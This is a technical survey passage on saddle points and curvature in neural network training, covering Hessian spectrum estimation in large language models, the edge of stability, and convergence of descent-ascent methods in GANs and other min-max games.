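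Monitoring the gradient instead doesn't solve the problem. In the two-pattern example, the gradient norm is about 0.003 at the start, smaller than its value of about 0.01 on the second plateau. The loss on held-out data doesn't help either, because the network's outputs barely change near a saddle. A random kick followed by a waiting time, as in perturbed gradient descent, can reveal a strict saddle. But after a kick that sets every weight to 0.01, the two-weight network takes 4 units of time to escape and the three-weight network takes 98. With a waiting time chosen for strict saddles, the test would therefore classify the three-weight network's degenerate saddle as a minimum.

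Stopping on a plateau can be the right choice. In the two-layer linear network, the stopping time limits the rank, since a run that ends at time s·log(1/ρ) has learned only the patterns with singular values above 1/(2s). If the pattern with singular value ½ came from random errors in the data, a run that stopped on the second plateau would predict new data better than one that continued. If the pattern were real, the stopped network would miss it. The training loss curve looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data that the network has not trained on.

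Training for longer can also carry a run past the best solution. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study small tanh networks trained on noisy data. They prove that the parameter settings that reproduce the true function exactly are almost surely not critical points of the training loss, so a run that comes near them must move on. In their account, the run first crosses a plateau, then passes through a nearly optimal region, and finally settles where it fits the noise.

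They prove less about the final stage than their summary suggests. Their theorem shows that, under conditions on the amount of data and noise, only one parameter setting, apart from its symmetric copies, reaches the lowest training loss. They do not prove that training runs reach that setting, and in the similarly small networks of Martinelli and colleagues, some runs ended at points with duplicated units instead. Maleknia and Sato conjecture, but do not prove, that saddles organise both the plateau and the nearly optimal region.

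The loss is also an unreliable guide for setting the learning rate. Martin and colleagues point out that a schedule tuned to the loss could disturb the early alignment, since the loss is flat during alignment. They have not tested how much harm this does in practice.

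## What measured curvature says about where training ends

The loss can stop falling near a saddle, near a minimum or on a very gentle slope. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the loss alone, so they measure the Hessian's eigenvalues at the weights where training stopped, and they nearly always find some negative ones. Negative eigenvalues alone do not prove that a run ended near a saddle, because a saddle also requires a zero gradient. Both the gradient and the curvature depend on the data used to measure them.

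### Estimating the extreme curvatures

The Hessian of a network with 120 billion parameters has about 10²² entries, far too many to store. Multiplying it by a single vector v is much easier, because the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v:

Hv ≈ (∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ − εv)) / 2ε

This takes two gradient computations. If v has length 1, the overlap v·Hv is the curvature of the loss along v.

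The Lanczos method uses such products to estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector q of length 1 and repeats three instructions:

1. Compute Hq and record the curvature α = q·Hq.
2. Subtract from Hq its components along q and along the vector before it.
3. Record the length β of the remainder, then scale the remainder to length 1 and use it as the next q.

The recorded numbers form a small matrix, with the α's on the diagonal and the β's just above and below it. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate those of the Hessian, and the extreme ones usually become accurate first. For x² − y², starting along the line x = y gives α = 0 and β = 2. The next vector lies along x = −y and again gives α = 0. The matrix therefore has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and its eigenvalues, 2 and −2, are exactly those of the Hessian.

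Apart from numerical errors, every Ritz value lies between the Hessian's lowest and highest eigenvalues, so a negative Ritz value means the Hessian has an eigenvalue at least as negative. If no Ritz value is negative, the Hessian may still have small negative eigenvalues.

In a large network, a few Ritz values have to represent billions of eigenvalues. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, ran 10 Lanczos steps on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, using a sample of news text. One Ritz value, about 10⁻⁶, represented nearly all the eigenvalues. The other nine ranged from about −72,160 to 23,686 and together represented a few dozen.

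Rounding errors limit the number of steps. The vectors q should all be perpendicular, but rounding gradually makes them less so, and the method then finds the same eigenvalue several times. Correcting this requires storing every vector, each as large as the model. Without the correction, Granziol found several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 steps on a smaller model, and therefore advises using fewer than 20 steps. The 70-billion-parameter result probably contains a ghost too, because its two lowest values differ by only 1% and one of them has about a ten-thousandth of the weight that a single eigenvalue should have.

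The measurement also depends on the distance ε. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested several values on a language model with 160 million parameters. The large eigenvalues stood out when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ rounding errors hid them, and at 10⁻² the two gradients were taken too far apart to measure local curvature.

Small samples of data exaggerate negative curvature. Suppose half the examples have curvatures 1 and −1 along x and y, and the other half have −1 and 1. The average loss has no curvature, but the lowest Hessian eigenvalue for any single example is −1. In general, the lowest eigenvalue for a random sample is on average no higher than for the full data.

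### Small negative eigenvalues after long training

Early studies avoided most of these problems by using small networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed all the Hessian's eigenvalues for networks with around 5,000 parameters. Most were close to zero, and a few large positive ones were separated from the rest. In networks trained to sort points into clusters, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of clusters.

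Sagun and colleagues kept training well after the loss had stopped improving noticeably, yet some eigenvalues of the Hessian remained negative. These were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the large positive ones. Widening the hidden layers from 10 to 70 units left the proportion of negative eigenvalues unchanged. Sagun and colleagues concluded that training had not yet reached a local minimum, and that reaching one might take exponentially long.

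Their explanation for the small size of the negative eigenvalues splits the Hessian into two parts. If F is the network's output and ℓ is the loss as a function of that output, the Hessian for one example is

ℓ″·∇F∇Fᵀ + ℓ′·∇²F

The usual losses are convex in the network's output, so ℓ″ is never negative and the first part of the Hessian cannot contribute negative curvature. All negative curvature comes from the second part, which is proportional to ℓ′. For the squared error, ℓ′ is the network's error on each example, so the second part shrinks as the network fits the data.

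The network with two weights in series and loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)² illustrates both parts of the Hessian. At (1.01, 1.01) the output is 1.0201, slightly above the target of 1. The first part has curvature 2.04 along w₁ = w₂ and none along w₁ = −w₂. The second part adds 0.02 along w₁ = w₂ and −0.02 along w₁ = −w₂, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 2.06 and −0.02. This point has mixed curvature even though it is close to the minimum at (1, 1) and far from the saddle at the origin.

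Negative curvature may also extend only a short distance. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) studied LeNet, an image classifier with 3.3 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits. They computed the most extreme eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, then measured the true loss along each eigenvector. The quadratic approximation stayed acceptable along the direction with the largest positive curvature, even for a step equal to the full gradient component, but along the most negative direction it broke down beyond about a twentieth of that step.

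They also searched for the step size that lowered the loss most along each eigenvector. For positive eigenvalues, it was close to 1/λ, as the quadratic approximation predicts. For negative eigenvalues, it was unrelated to 1/|λ|, the scaling that the saddle-free Newton method uses. The negative directions also changed quickly. The direction with the most negative curvature at training step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps, while the direction of largest positive curvature stayed about the same.

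Nevertheless, a single negative direction typically allowed a larger fall in the loss than a single positive one, and this potential gain did not diminish during training. The positive directions still offered more in total because there were many more of them. Alain and colleagues tested only one network with one training method, and their figures leave out the more than 99.99% of eigenvalues that are close to zero.

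### Language models and the choice of text

Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They ran 10 Lanczos steps, without correcting for ghosts, on 64-token sequences (tokens are words or pieces of words) from wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which they interpret to mean that the model had not memorised this text, so the loss on it could still fall steeply. They call the result "only indicative", since they did not know what data OpenAI had trained on and lacked the resources to repeat the test with more text.

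The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave a similar result. On Wikipedia text, its Ritz values ranged from about −82,200 to 21,400, so the strongest negative curvature was almost four times as large in magnitude as the strongest positive curvature. Sagun and colleagues found the reverse in small networks evaluated on the networks' training data.

Granziol tested whether the choice of text explains the difference, using a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose training data, the Pile, is public. On samples of the Pile, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample grew. On Wikipedia text, larger samples made all the eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. The comparison is imperfect because the Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia.

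A negative eigenvalue shows that some small change to the weights would lower the loss on the text used for the measurement, but it cannot show that training ended at a saddle of the training loss. Suppose the training loss is x² + y² and the loss on some other text is x² + 2x − ½y². Training ends at the origin, the minimum of the training loss. At that point, the Hessian of the loss on the other text has eigenvalues 2 and −1, but the gradient is (2, 0) rather than zero, so the origin is not a saddle of that loss either.

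Measurements taken on training text during training avoid this problem. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 787 million parameters on web text. They found negative curvature throughout, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. This is compatible with the Pythia result, since 20 Lanczos steps can miss negative eigenvalues that small.

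Cai and colleagues then replaced the loss at a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and continued training on it. This run diverged at every learning rate, as expected for a quadratic with a negative eigenvalue, while training on the real loss remained stable. The real loss must therefore stop curving downward along these directions, or the directions must change before the run has gone far, as in the LeNet experiments.

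### A slope, a saddle or a nearly flat valley

To decide what kind of place a run has reached, one has to consider the gradient together with the negative eigenvalues:

| Where training stops | Gradient of the training loss | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| on a slope | clearly non-zero | can have any size |
| near a saddle | close to zero | stay negative as the gradient shrinks |
| in a nearly flat valley | shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum | shrink towards zero as well |

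Gradient measurements suggest that some large networks are still on a slope when training ends. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the gradient of the full training loss. With well-suited optimisers, its norm fell during training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for the language model GPT-2, although the loss kept improving, and it rose on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Those last two runs were not approaching a critical point of any kind.

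Some losses have no useful critical point to approach. In a network with normalisation layers, some weights can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the output. If the loss also penalises the size of the weights, shrinking these weights always lowers it. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that such a loss has no critical point unless these weights are all zero.

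Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, argue for the saddle reading in quantisation-aware training. Quantisation stores each of a network's weights in a few bits, so that the network needs less memory and computation to run. Quantisation-aware training keeps a precise copy of the weights, computes the gradient at their rounded values and applies it to the precise copy. With LLaMA-3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, progress slowed after 10,000 steps. On the training data, positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common, and a growing share of eigenvalues were close to zero. With 3-bit weights, that share rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps, and with 1-bit weights it reached 63%.

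The gradient's norm was only 0.1% to 1% of the weights' norm, but that does not establish how close the saddle was. In a quadratic approximation, the distance to the critical point along an eigenvector is the gradient's component along that eigenvector divided by |λ|. Li and colleagues counted eigenvalues below 0.001 in size as zero. If most of the gradient lay along eigenvectors with such small eigenvalues, the critical point would be at least as far away as the weight vector is long, and the run would be in one of the gradient-flat regions that Frye and colleagues described.

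At regular intervals, they then moved the precise weights part of the way towards their rounded values, and they computed gradients at randomly perturbed weights. Training became 1.5 to 4 times faster. In a test with 2-bit weights, moving the precise weights 40% of the way raised the largest absolute eigenvalue by 84%. These results support the claim that flatness slowed training, but stronger curvature would also help on a gentle slope or in a valley.

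Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain small negative eigenvalues with a valley whose floor consists entirely of minima. The function ½x²(2 − y²) has such a floor along the y-axis between −1.4 and 1.4. At (0.1, 0), just beside the floor, the loss is 0.01, and the curvature is 2 across the valley and −0.01 along it. The negative curvature is proportional to the loss and disappears on the floor. A run that keeps bouncing slightly above the floor would always show negative curvature.

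They tested this on a network with 6,220 parameters and 500 handwritten digits. Starting from a minimum, they continued training with various batch sizes and learning rates, so that the runs levelled off at different losses. As predicted, the sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly proportional to the training loss, a relationship that the saddle reading does not predict.

The argument for the valley reading assumes that the valley floor is straight. The floor of the two-weight network is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and at (1.01, 1.01) the loss is only 0.0002 while the negative curvature is −0.02. There the negative curvature shrinks with the square root of the loss, much more slowly than the loss itself. The argument also relies on a training loss near zero. A language model cannot predict every next word of its training text, so some error remains, and so does the part of the Hessian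 that can produce negative curvature. The valley reading is therefore best supported for small networks that fit their data almost perfectly.

### Positive curvature and the edge of stability

Strong positive curvature can also keep a run from settling, even near a minimum. When λ exceeds 2/η, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is below −1, so each step crosses the valley and ends farther from the minimum.

Deep learning runs often operate at this limit. Cohen and colleagues found that during gradient descent on all the training data, the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays at or just above that value, a regime they call the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit.

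The two-weight network shows why training can cross the limit without diverging. The sharpness at each of its minima is w₁² + w₂², and with η = 0.5 the limit is 4. From (2, 0.4), gradient flow would end at a minimum with sharpness 4.33. Gradient descent cannot settle there, and its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.062 over the first six steps. But each step also multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error, so larger oscillations bring the two weights closer in size faster. This moves the run towards minima with lower sharpness, until the oscillation dies out and the run settles near (1.81, 0.55), where the sharpness is 3.6. In larger networks, something keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so the oscillation continues.

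The limit applies even if there is no minimum nearby. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it by comparing consecutive steps. The change in the gradient between two points equals the average Hessian between them times the step, so

next step = (I − ηH̄) × current step

where H̄ is that average Hessian. If each step exactly reverses the previous one, the curvature along the step must be 2/η.

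*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports curvature measurements from 26 training runs. The average curvature along the step was within 0.2% of 2/η in every run. The sharpness at individual points was 5% to 14% higher, and two to six eigenvalues exceeded 2/η at once.

For large models, even the sharpness takes a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, use a substitute that requires only five or six evaluations of the loss. They search along the direction of the next update for the smallest learning rate at which a step would raise the loss, then divide two by that rate to get the critical sharpness.

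Under gradient descent on a quadratic, the critical sharpness is an average of all the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient. On x² − y² at (1, 0.5) it is 1.2, although the largest eigenvalue is 2. At (0.5, 1) a step of any length lowers the loss, so there is no critical learning rate. Critical sharpness therefore combines upward and downward curvature, and we can't tell from it how much of each there is.

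Kalra and colleagues measured the critical sharpness of saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The critical sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and a second stage of 50 billion tokens. The developers lowered the learning rate η over the same period, which raised the limit on sharpness. With Adam, the limit applies to the Hessian after Adam's rescaling and is higher than for plain gradient descent. It is 38/η at the common momentum setting of 0.9 without weight decay.

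Whether a run is still oscillating when it ends depends on its learning rate. Cai and colleagues repeated their test with the negative curvature removed. The quadratic approximation remained stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so training was close to the limit of stability. Runs were often this close to the limit, but not always, and they were not when the learning rate had become small enough or the batches were too small. A run whose learning rate decays towards zero may therefore leave the edge of stability before it ends.

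*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* reports that networks whose training is statistically stable do better on new data, even if their weights keep moving.

### Proofs that training misses the global minimum

A training run can converge and still end above the lowest possible loss. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, prove that as ReLU networks grow, the probability that training never reaches the lowest possible loss tends to 1. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam and several other methods, with any learning rates.

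Training can fail to reach the lowest loss because of inactive neurons, rather than a saddle or an oscillation. If a random start makes a ReLU neuron inactive for every possible example, its gradient is zero, and training never changes it. Do and colleagues show that a large network almost certainly starts with at least three such neurons in its first layer, and that a network with three of them cannot reach the lowest loss.

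In a network with one input between −1 and 1, and normally distributed starting weights and biases of equal scale, a neuron is inactive with probability ¼. With 100 neurons, the chance of having fewer than three inactive ones is about 2 in 10 billion. The probability that a neuron is inactive falls quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs it is below 1 in 70,000, so the first layer would need more than 200,000 neurons to have three inactive ones on average.

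The theorem also assumes that even the best weights leave some error, which excludes networks large enough to fit their data perfectly. Do and colleagues emphasise that training may still reach a loss close to the lowest possible. They also cite a result that Adam cannot converge to any point if its learning rate stays above some positive value.

Curvature measurements cannot detect inactive neurons that keep a network above the lowest loss, because these neurons contribute only zeros to the gradient and the Hessian.

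## When the saddle point is the solution

In a min-max problem, one group of parameters x should lower a function f(x, y) while another group y should raise it. The solution is usually a saddle point, so a good method has to settle there. The natural candidate is descent-ascent, which takes a descent step in x and an ascent step in y:

x ← x − η·∂f/∂x and y ← y + η·∂f/∂y

Researchers call the two groups players, because the problem is a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

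### Generative adversarial networks and adversarial training

The best-known example in machine learning is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. A generator turns random numbers into synthetic data, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator gives each picture a probability D of being real. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, writes their shared objective as

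f = average of log D over real pictures + average of log(1 − D) over generated pictures

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise f and the generator's weights to lower it. For a fixed generator, f is highest when D = p/(p + q) for every picture, where p and q are the densities of real and generated data there. With this D, f equals −log 4 if the two distributions are identical and is higher otherwise. At the solution, the generator therefore reproduces the real distribution and D is ½ everywhere.

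Training programs alternate one or more ascent steps on the discriminator with one descent step on the generator. Barnett describes two common failures. In the first, the discriminator rejects generated pictures with near certainty, and the generator hardly learns because its gradient is proportional to D. At D = 0.001 the gradient is 500 times weaker than at D = ½. The second, mode collapse, occurs when the generator reaches its optimum against a fixed discriminator. It then produces only the picture that the discriminator rates most highly, whatever random numbers it receives.

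The smallest GAN, called the Dirac-GAN, has one weight per player. Suppose the real data are always the number 0, the generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator gives any number u the probability 1/(1 + e^(−yu)) of being real. Then f = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(xy)), which near the origin is approximately −log 4 − ½xy. Apart from an added constant and a constant factor, this is the saddle xy.

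Adversarial training is a min-max problem too. The weights are adjusted to lower a network's loss while an adversary makes small changes to the inputs to raise it, so that the network learns to withstand manipulated inputs. For example, if a model has one weight w, an input of 1 and a target of 1, and the adversary can add any δ between −0.1 and 0.1 to the input, the loss is ½(1 − w(1 + δ))². The weight that minimizes the worst-case loss is w = 1, for which the error is never above 0.1.

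Descent-ascent with equal learning rates can instead end at δ = 0.1 and w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, where the loss and both gradients are zero. But if the adversary then switches to δ = −0.1, the error is 0.18. To avoid this, programs usually take several ascent steps on the change to the input for each descent step on the weights.

### Three notions of a solution

Whether descent-ascent "converges to a solution" depends on the definition of a solution. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, compare several. With one variable per player, and subscripts for second derivatives, the tests are simple:

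| Notion | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| critical point | both slopes are zero | f_x = f_y = 0 |
| strict local Nash equilibrium | each player's choice is the best nearby reply to the other's | critical point with f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0 |
| strict local minmax point | x minimises the value that f takes after y has replied | critical point with f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0 |

Every strict local Nash equilibrium is also a strict local minmax point, but not the other way round. The minmax definition takes the order of play into account, which suits adversarial training because the attacker sees the finished weights.

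On convex-concave functions, which never curve downward in x or upward in y, the critical points are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria, where neither player gains by moving alone. For f(x, y) = xy, the origin is such an equilibrium but not a strict one, because when x is zero, changing y has no effect on f, and vice versa.

### The same curvatures, three outcomes

On x² − y², descent-ascent multiplies both x and y by 1 − 2η at each step, so it converges to the saddle from every start if η is below 1, unlike plain descent or plain ascent. This works because x minimises a function that curves upward and y maximises one that curves downward. On y² − x², both curvatures are reversed, so each coordinate grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per step and every run moves away from the saddle.

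The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2 in both cases, so mixed curvature alone does not decide the outcome. What matters is how the curved directions lie relative to the players' variables. Rotating x² − y² by an angle φ gives

(x² − y²)·cos 2φ + 2xy·sin 2φ

The eigenvalues remain 2 and −2, and plain descent behaves as before but along rotated directions. Under the continuous-time limit of descent-ascent, however, the distance from the saddle changes by a factor of e^(−2t·cos 2φ) in time t. The flow converges if φ is below 45 degrees and diverges if φ is between 45 and 90 degrees. At exactly 45 degrees the function is 2xy, and the flow circles the saddle forever.

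On xy itself, the flow obeys dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, which keeps x² + y² constant, so it circles the saddle. The flow on the Dirac-GAN also circles the saddle, at any distance from it. On xy, a finite step follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it. One simultaneous step of size η multiplies the distance from the saddle by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, each step adds about half a percent, and after 100 steps the distance has grown 1.64-fold. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

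Plain descent on xy shrinks the component along x = y by a factor of 1 − η per step and grows the component along x = −y by 1 + η. After 100 steps at η = 0.1, the growing component is about 13,800 times as large. Plain ascent does the same with the two lines exchanged. Both methods leave the saddle much faster than simultaneous descent-ascent does, but each converges from one line of starting points. Under simultaneous descent-ascent, the distance from the saddle grows by the same factor from every starting point except the saddle.

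A little curvature of the right sign is enough for convergence, but convergence may be slow. On ½γx² + xy − ½γy², simultaneous steps converge if the step size η is below 2γ/(1 + γ²), and at the best step size each step multiplies the distance to the saddle point by 1/√(1 + γ²). Reducing that distance a thousandfold takes about 1,400 steps for γ = 0.1 and about 138,000 for γ = 0.01.

This function is strongly convex-concave, meaning its curvature in x and its downward curvature in y stay above some positive constant. For such functions, descent-ascent brings the parameters themselves to the unique equilibrium. Shugart and Altschuler note that the number of steps grows with the square of the ratio of the largest curvature to that constant.

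### Extragradient steps, taking turns and averaging

Without such curvature, the method has to change. The table compares several methods on xy. All start at (1, 0) and take 100 steps with η = 0.1:

| Method | Distance from the saddle after 100 steps | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| plain descent | about 9,700 | 100 |
| simultaneous descent-ascent | 1.64 | 100 |
| alternating descent-ascent | between 0.98 and 1.03 | 100 |
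| extragradient | 0.61 | 200 |
| optimistic descent-ascent | 0.61 | 100 |

The extragradient method, which dates from the 1970s, takes a trial step of descent-ascent, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to take the real step from the original point. On xy, the trial point lies further round the circle, so the real step points partly inwards. Each step multiplies the distance to the saddle point by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for every learning rate η below 1. The best learning rate, about 0.71, reduces the distance a thousandfold in about 50 steps.

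Optimistic descent-ascent saves the extra computation by extrapolating from the previous gradient. It moves along twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

Both methods converge on all smooth convex-concave functions that have an equilibrium. According to Shugart and Altschuler, the squared gradient norm at the last of T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Pulling each step slightly back towards the starting point, called anchoring, improves this to 1/T². These results guarantee a small gradient rather than a short distance to the solution. No method could guarantee a distance at a fixed rate on every such function, because a function like γx² can be so flat that even a distant point has a tiny gradient.

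A third common measure, the duality gap, is the most that f could rise if only y changed, plus the most it could fall if only x changed. For f = xy, the gap is infinite everywhere except at the saddle, so researchers mostly use it when the variables are bounded.

Players can also take turns, so that y responds to the updated x. Alternating descent-ascent on xy keeps the quantity x² + y² − ηxy constant. For η below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the saddle, so the run neither escapes nor converges. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove the same for games of the form x·Ay with any matrix A, if the geometric mean of the two learning rates is below 2 divided by A's largest singular value.

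In the proof, each half-step is a shear along one player's axes, so it preserves volume. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, if a method preserves volume and its runs stay bounded, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Each simultaneous step on xy instead multiplies areas by 1 + η².

With alternating steps, the average of the iterates converges to the saddle. Each step changes x by −ηy, so the average of y over T steps is (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT). Since x stays bounded, this average tends to zero like 1/T, and so does the average of x. After 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, the average is within about 0.02 of the saddle. With simultaneous steps, x_T grows exponentially, and the average after 1,000 steps is 1.4 from the saddle, farther than the starting point.

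*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a 1/T rate for bilinear games with an equilibrium in the interior of the allowed region. The rate must be for an average, because a run that starts close to such an equilibrium never reaches the bounds, so it cycles as it does on xy.

Averages help less when the variables are the weights of a network. Shugart and Altschuler point out that averaging the weights of many GANs along a cycle generally doesn't produce a sensible GAN, so results about the last or best point are more useful. However, Fiez and Ratliff found that a moving average that favours recent weights improved their generated images when they tuned it together with the learning rates.

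Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, speeds up ordinary descent but makes descent-ascent on xy diverge faster. Subtracting a fraction instead helps if the players also take turns. Subtracting half of the previous step reduces the distance in the example to about 0.87 after 100 steps. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) asks whether any convergence guarantee holds for convex-concave functions in general. Shugart and Altschuler report that they have since resolved the question.

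### Different learning rates for the two players

In the adversarial example, the attacker needed to move faster than the weights. Giving y a learning rate τ times that of x formalises this. It can help when the objective has curvature in y. It does not help on xy, where learning rates α for x and β for y multiply the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + αβ) per step on average.

Fiez and Ratliff give an example that reduces, for one variable per player, to

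f = −x² − 2xy − ½y²

For any x, the best reply is y = −2x, which turns f into x², so the origin is a strict local minmax point. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because f curves downward in x when y is fixed. If x and y move at equal rates, the flow spirals away from the origin, and its distance grows roughly like e^(t/2). If y moves τ = 3 times as fast as x, the flow spirals in, and the distance shrinks roughly like e^(−t/2). The flow converges only when τ > 2. When y moves quickly, it stays near its best reply, so x effectively descends on x².

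Descent-ascent makes the opposite error on −f. At x = 0, −f equals ½y², so the maximising player is at a minimum and the origin is not a solution in either sense. With equal rates, descent-ascent still converges to the origin, and a ratio above 2 again reverses the outcome.

Fiez and Ratliff prove that this holds in general. If the curvatures in their tests are not zero, a critical point attracts the flow for all sufficiently large finite ratios exactly when it is a strict local minmax point. Critical points that attract with equal rates but are not minmax points repel once the ratio is large enough. With a suitably small learning rate for x, the result carries over to discrete steps, including steps with noisy gradients. These results apply only to runs that start near the point, and computing the required ratio takes the second derivatives there, which nobody knows in advance.

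Too large a ratio also causes trouble in a GAN, because a discriminator that is far ahead of the generator leaves it with almost no gradient. A common safeguard is a gradient penalty, which lowers the discriminator's score when its output changes steeply near real data. In the Dirac-GAN this adds −½μy² to f, where μ is the strength of the penalty. f then curves downward in y, and the circling flow becomes a damped oscillation.

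With μ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, simultaneous steps bring the Dirac-GAN to roughly a tenth of its starting distance from the saddle point in 100 steps. With μ = 5, the distance after 100 steps is still about 0.6 of its starting value, because the discriminator responds so weakly that the generator gets little gradient.

Under assumptions that include a generator able to reproduce the data, Fiez and Ratliff prove that a GAN with this penalty converges locally, for every ratio of learning rates, to a solution that is a strict local minmax point. They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The ratio considerably affected image quality, and the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

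### Steps in the wrong direction

Shugart and Altschuler asked whether descent-ascent could converge on xy by changing only the learning rates. If x uses rate α and y uses rate β, one simultaneous step multiplies every area by 1 + αβ. When both rates are positive or zero, areas never shrink, so runs cannot all converge. Equal rates, even negative ones, fail for the same reason, since αβ = α² is never negative. Constant rates fail because the update matrix then has eigenvalues 1 ± √(−αβ), and at least one has absolute value 1 or more. A successful schedule must therefore change over time, use different rates for x and y, and include some negative rates.

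Their schedule for bilinear and quadratic functions moves both players downhill and then both uphill. This alternation of plain descent and ascent converges to the saddle of any quadratic without zero eigenvalues. On xy with h = 0.1, 50 such pairs of steps reduce the distance to the saddle to 0.61 of its starting value. If the step sizes also vary in a suitable pattern, the method is as fast on bilinear games as any method that uses only gradients. The guarantee for bilinear games bounds the last point's distance from an equilibrium, while the one for general convex-concave quadratics bounds the gradient norm at the last point.

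Since equal and opposite steps cancel wherever the gradient is constant, Shugart and Altschuler changed the schedule for other convex-concave functions. A coin flip decides between two pairs of steps:

1. Both players move downhill by h times their gradients. Then only y moves, uphill.
2. Both players move uphill by h times their gradients. Then only x moves, downhill.

On average, a pair moves the parameters by about half an ordinary descent-ascent step of size h, plus a gradient descent step of size h²/2 on ½‖∇f‖². The ordinary part makes progress where the gradient is constant, and the added part pulls the parameters towards the saddle point where they would otherwise circle it. Consensus optimisation, a method already used for GANs, computes the same combination directly from second derivatives.

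For a convex-concave function whose curvature is at most L, the schedule works with any h below 1/(3L). The expected squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, falls like 1/T. This guarantees that some point of the run has a small gradient, but not that the last one does. On strongly convex-concave functions, the expected squared distance of the last point from the equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Neither proof covers random batches or functions that are not convex-concave, such as the objectives of real GANs.

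### Cycles and false solutions in nonconvex games

When both players are networks, a simple game can lie behind a complicated function of the weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study such hidden games. In the simplest one, the minimising player's parameters θ determine a probability P(θ), the maximising player's parameters φ determine a probability Q(φ), and the objective is

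(P(θ) − ½)·(Q(φ) − ½)

The solution is P = Q = ½. Under the descent-ascent flow, θ moves along the gradient of P, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of Q − ½, so it runs back and forth along a single curve. φ does the same. Flokas and colleagues find a conserved quantity, like the energy of a pendulum, and prove that the parameters repeat a cycle forever if both curves contain a point with probability ½ and neither player starts at a critical point of its own function.

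In hidden games with more strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its start if each probability is an S-shaped function of one parameter. With discrete steps, the conserved quantity never falls, so a run cannot converge to the equilibrium unless it starts there.

The time averages of P and Q do converge to ½ in the two-strategy game. These are averages of the players' behaviour, but averaging θ and φ could give a different result.

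Other starts lead to convergence away from the solution of the hidden game. Suppose P has a local maximum of 0.3 and Q has a local minimum of 0.2, and the run starts near both. Because P is below ½, ascent on the objective lowers Q to 0.2. Because Q is below ½, descent raises P to 0.3. Both players are then stuck at these values.

If the curvatures of P and Q are nonzero at this point, it is a strict local Nash equilibrium in the parameters. Such equilibria attract the flow at every ratio of learning rates, so changing the ratio does not help. Flokas and colleagues prove that these false solutions can attract a set of starting points with positive volume, both in the flow and in discrete steps.

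The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition is weaker than strong convexity, but gradient flow on a single function that satisfies it still converges exponentially fast to a global minimum. The condition is the Łojasiewicz inequality with μ = ½, required at every point, with height measured from the function's lowest value. The function x² + 3·sin²x satisfies it but is not convex. The two-sided version for min-max problems requires f to satisfy the condition as a function of x for every y, and −f to satisfy it as a function of y for every x.

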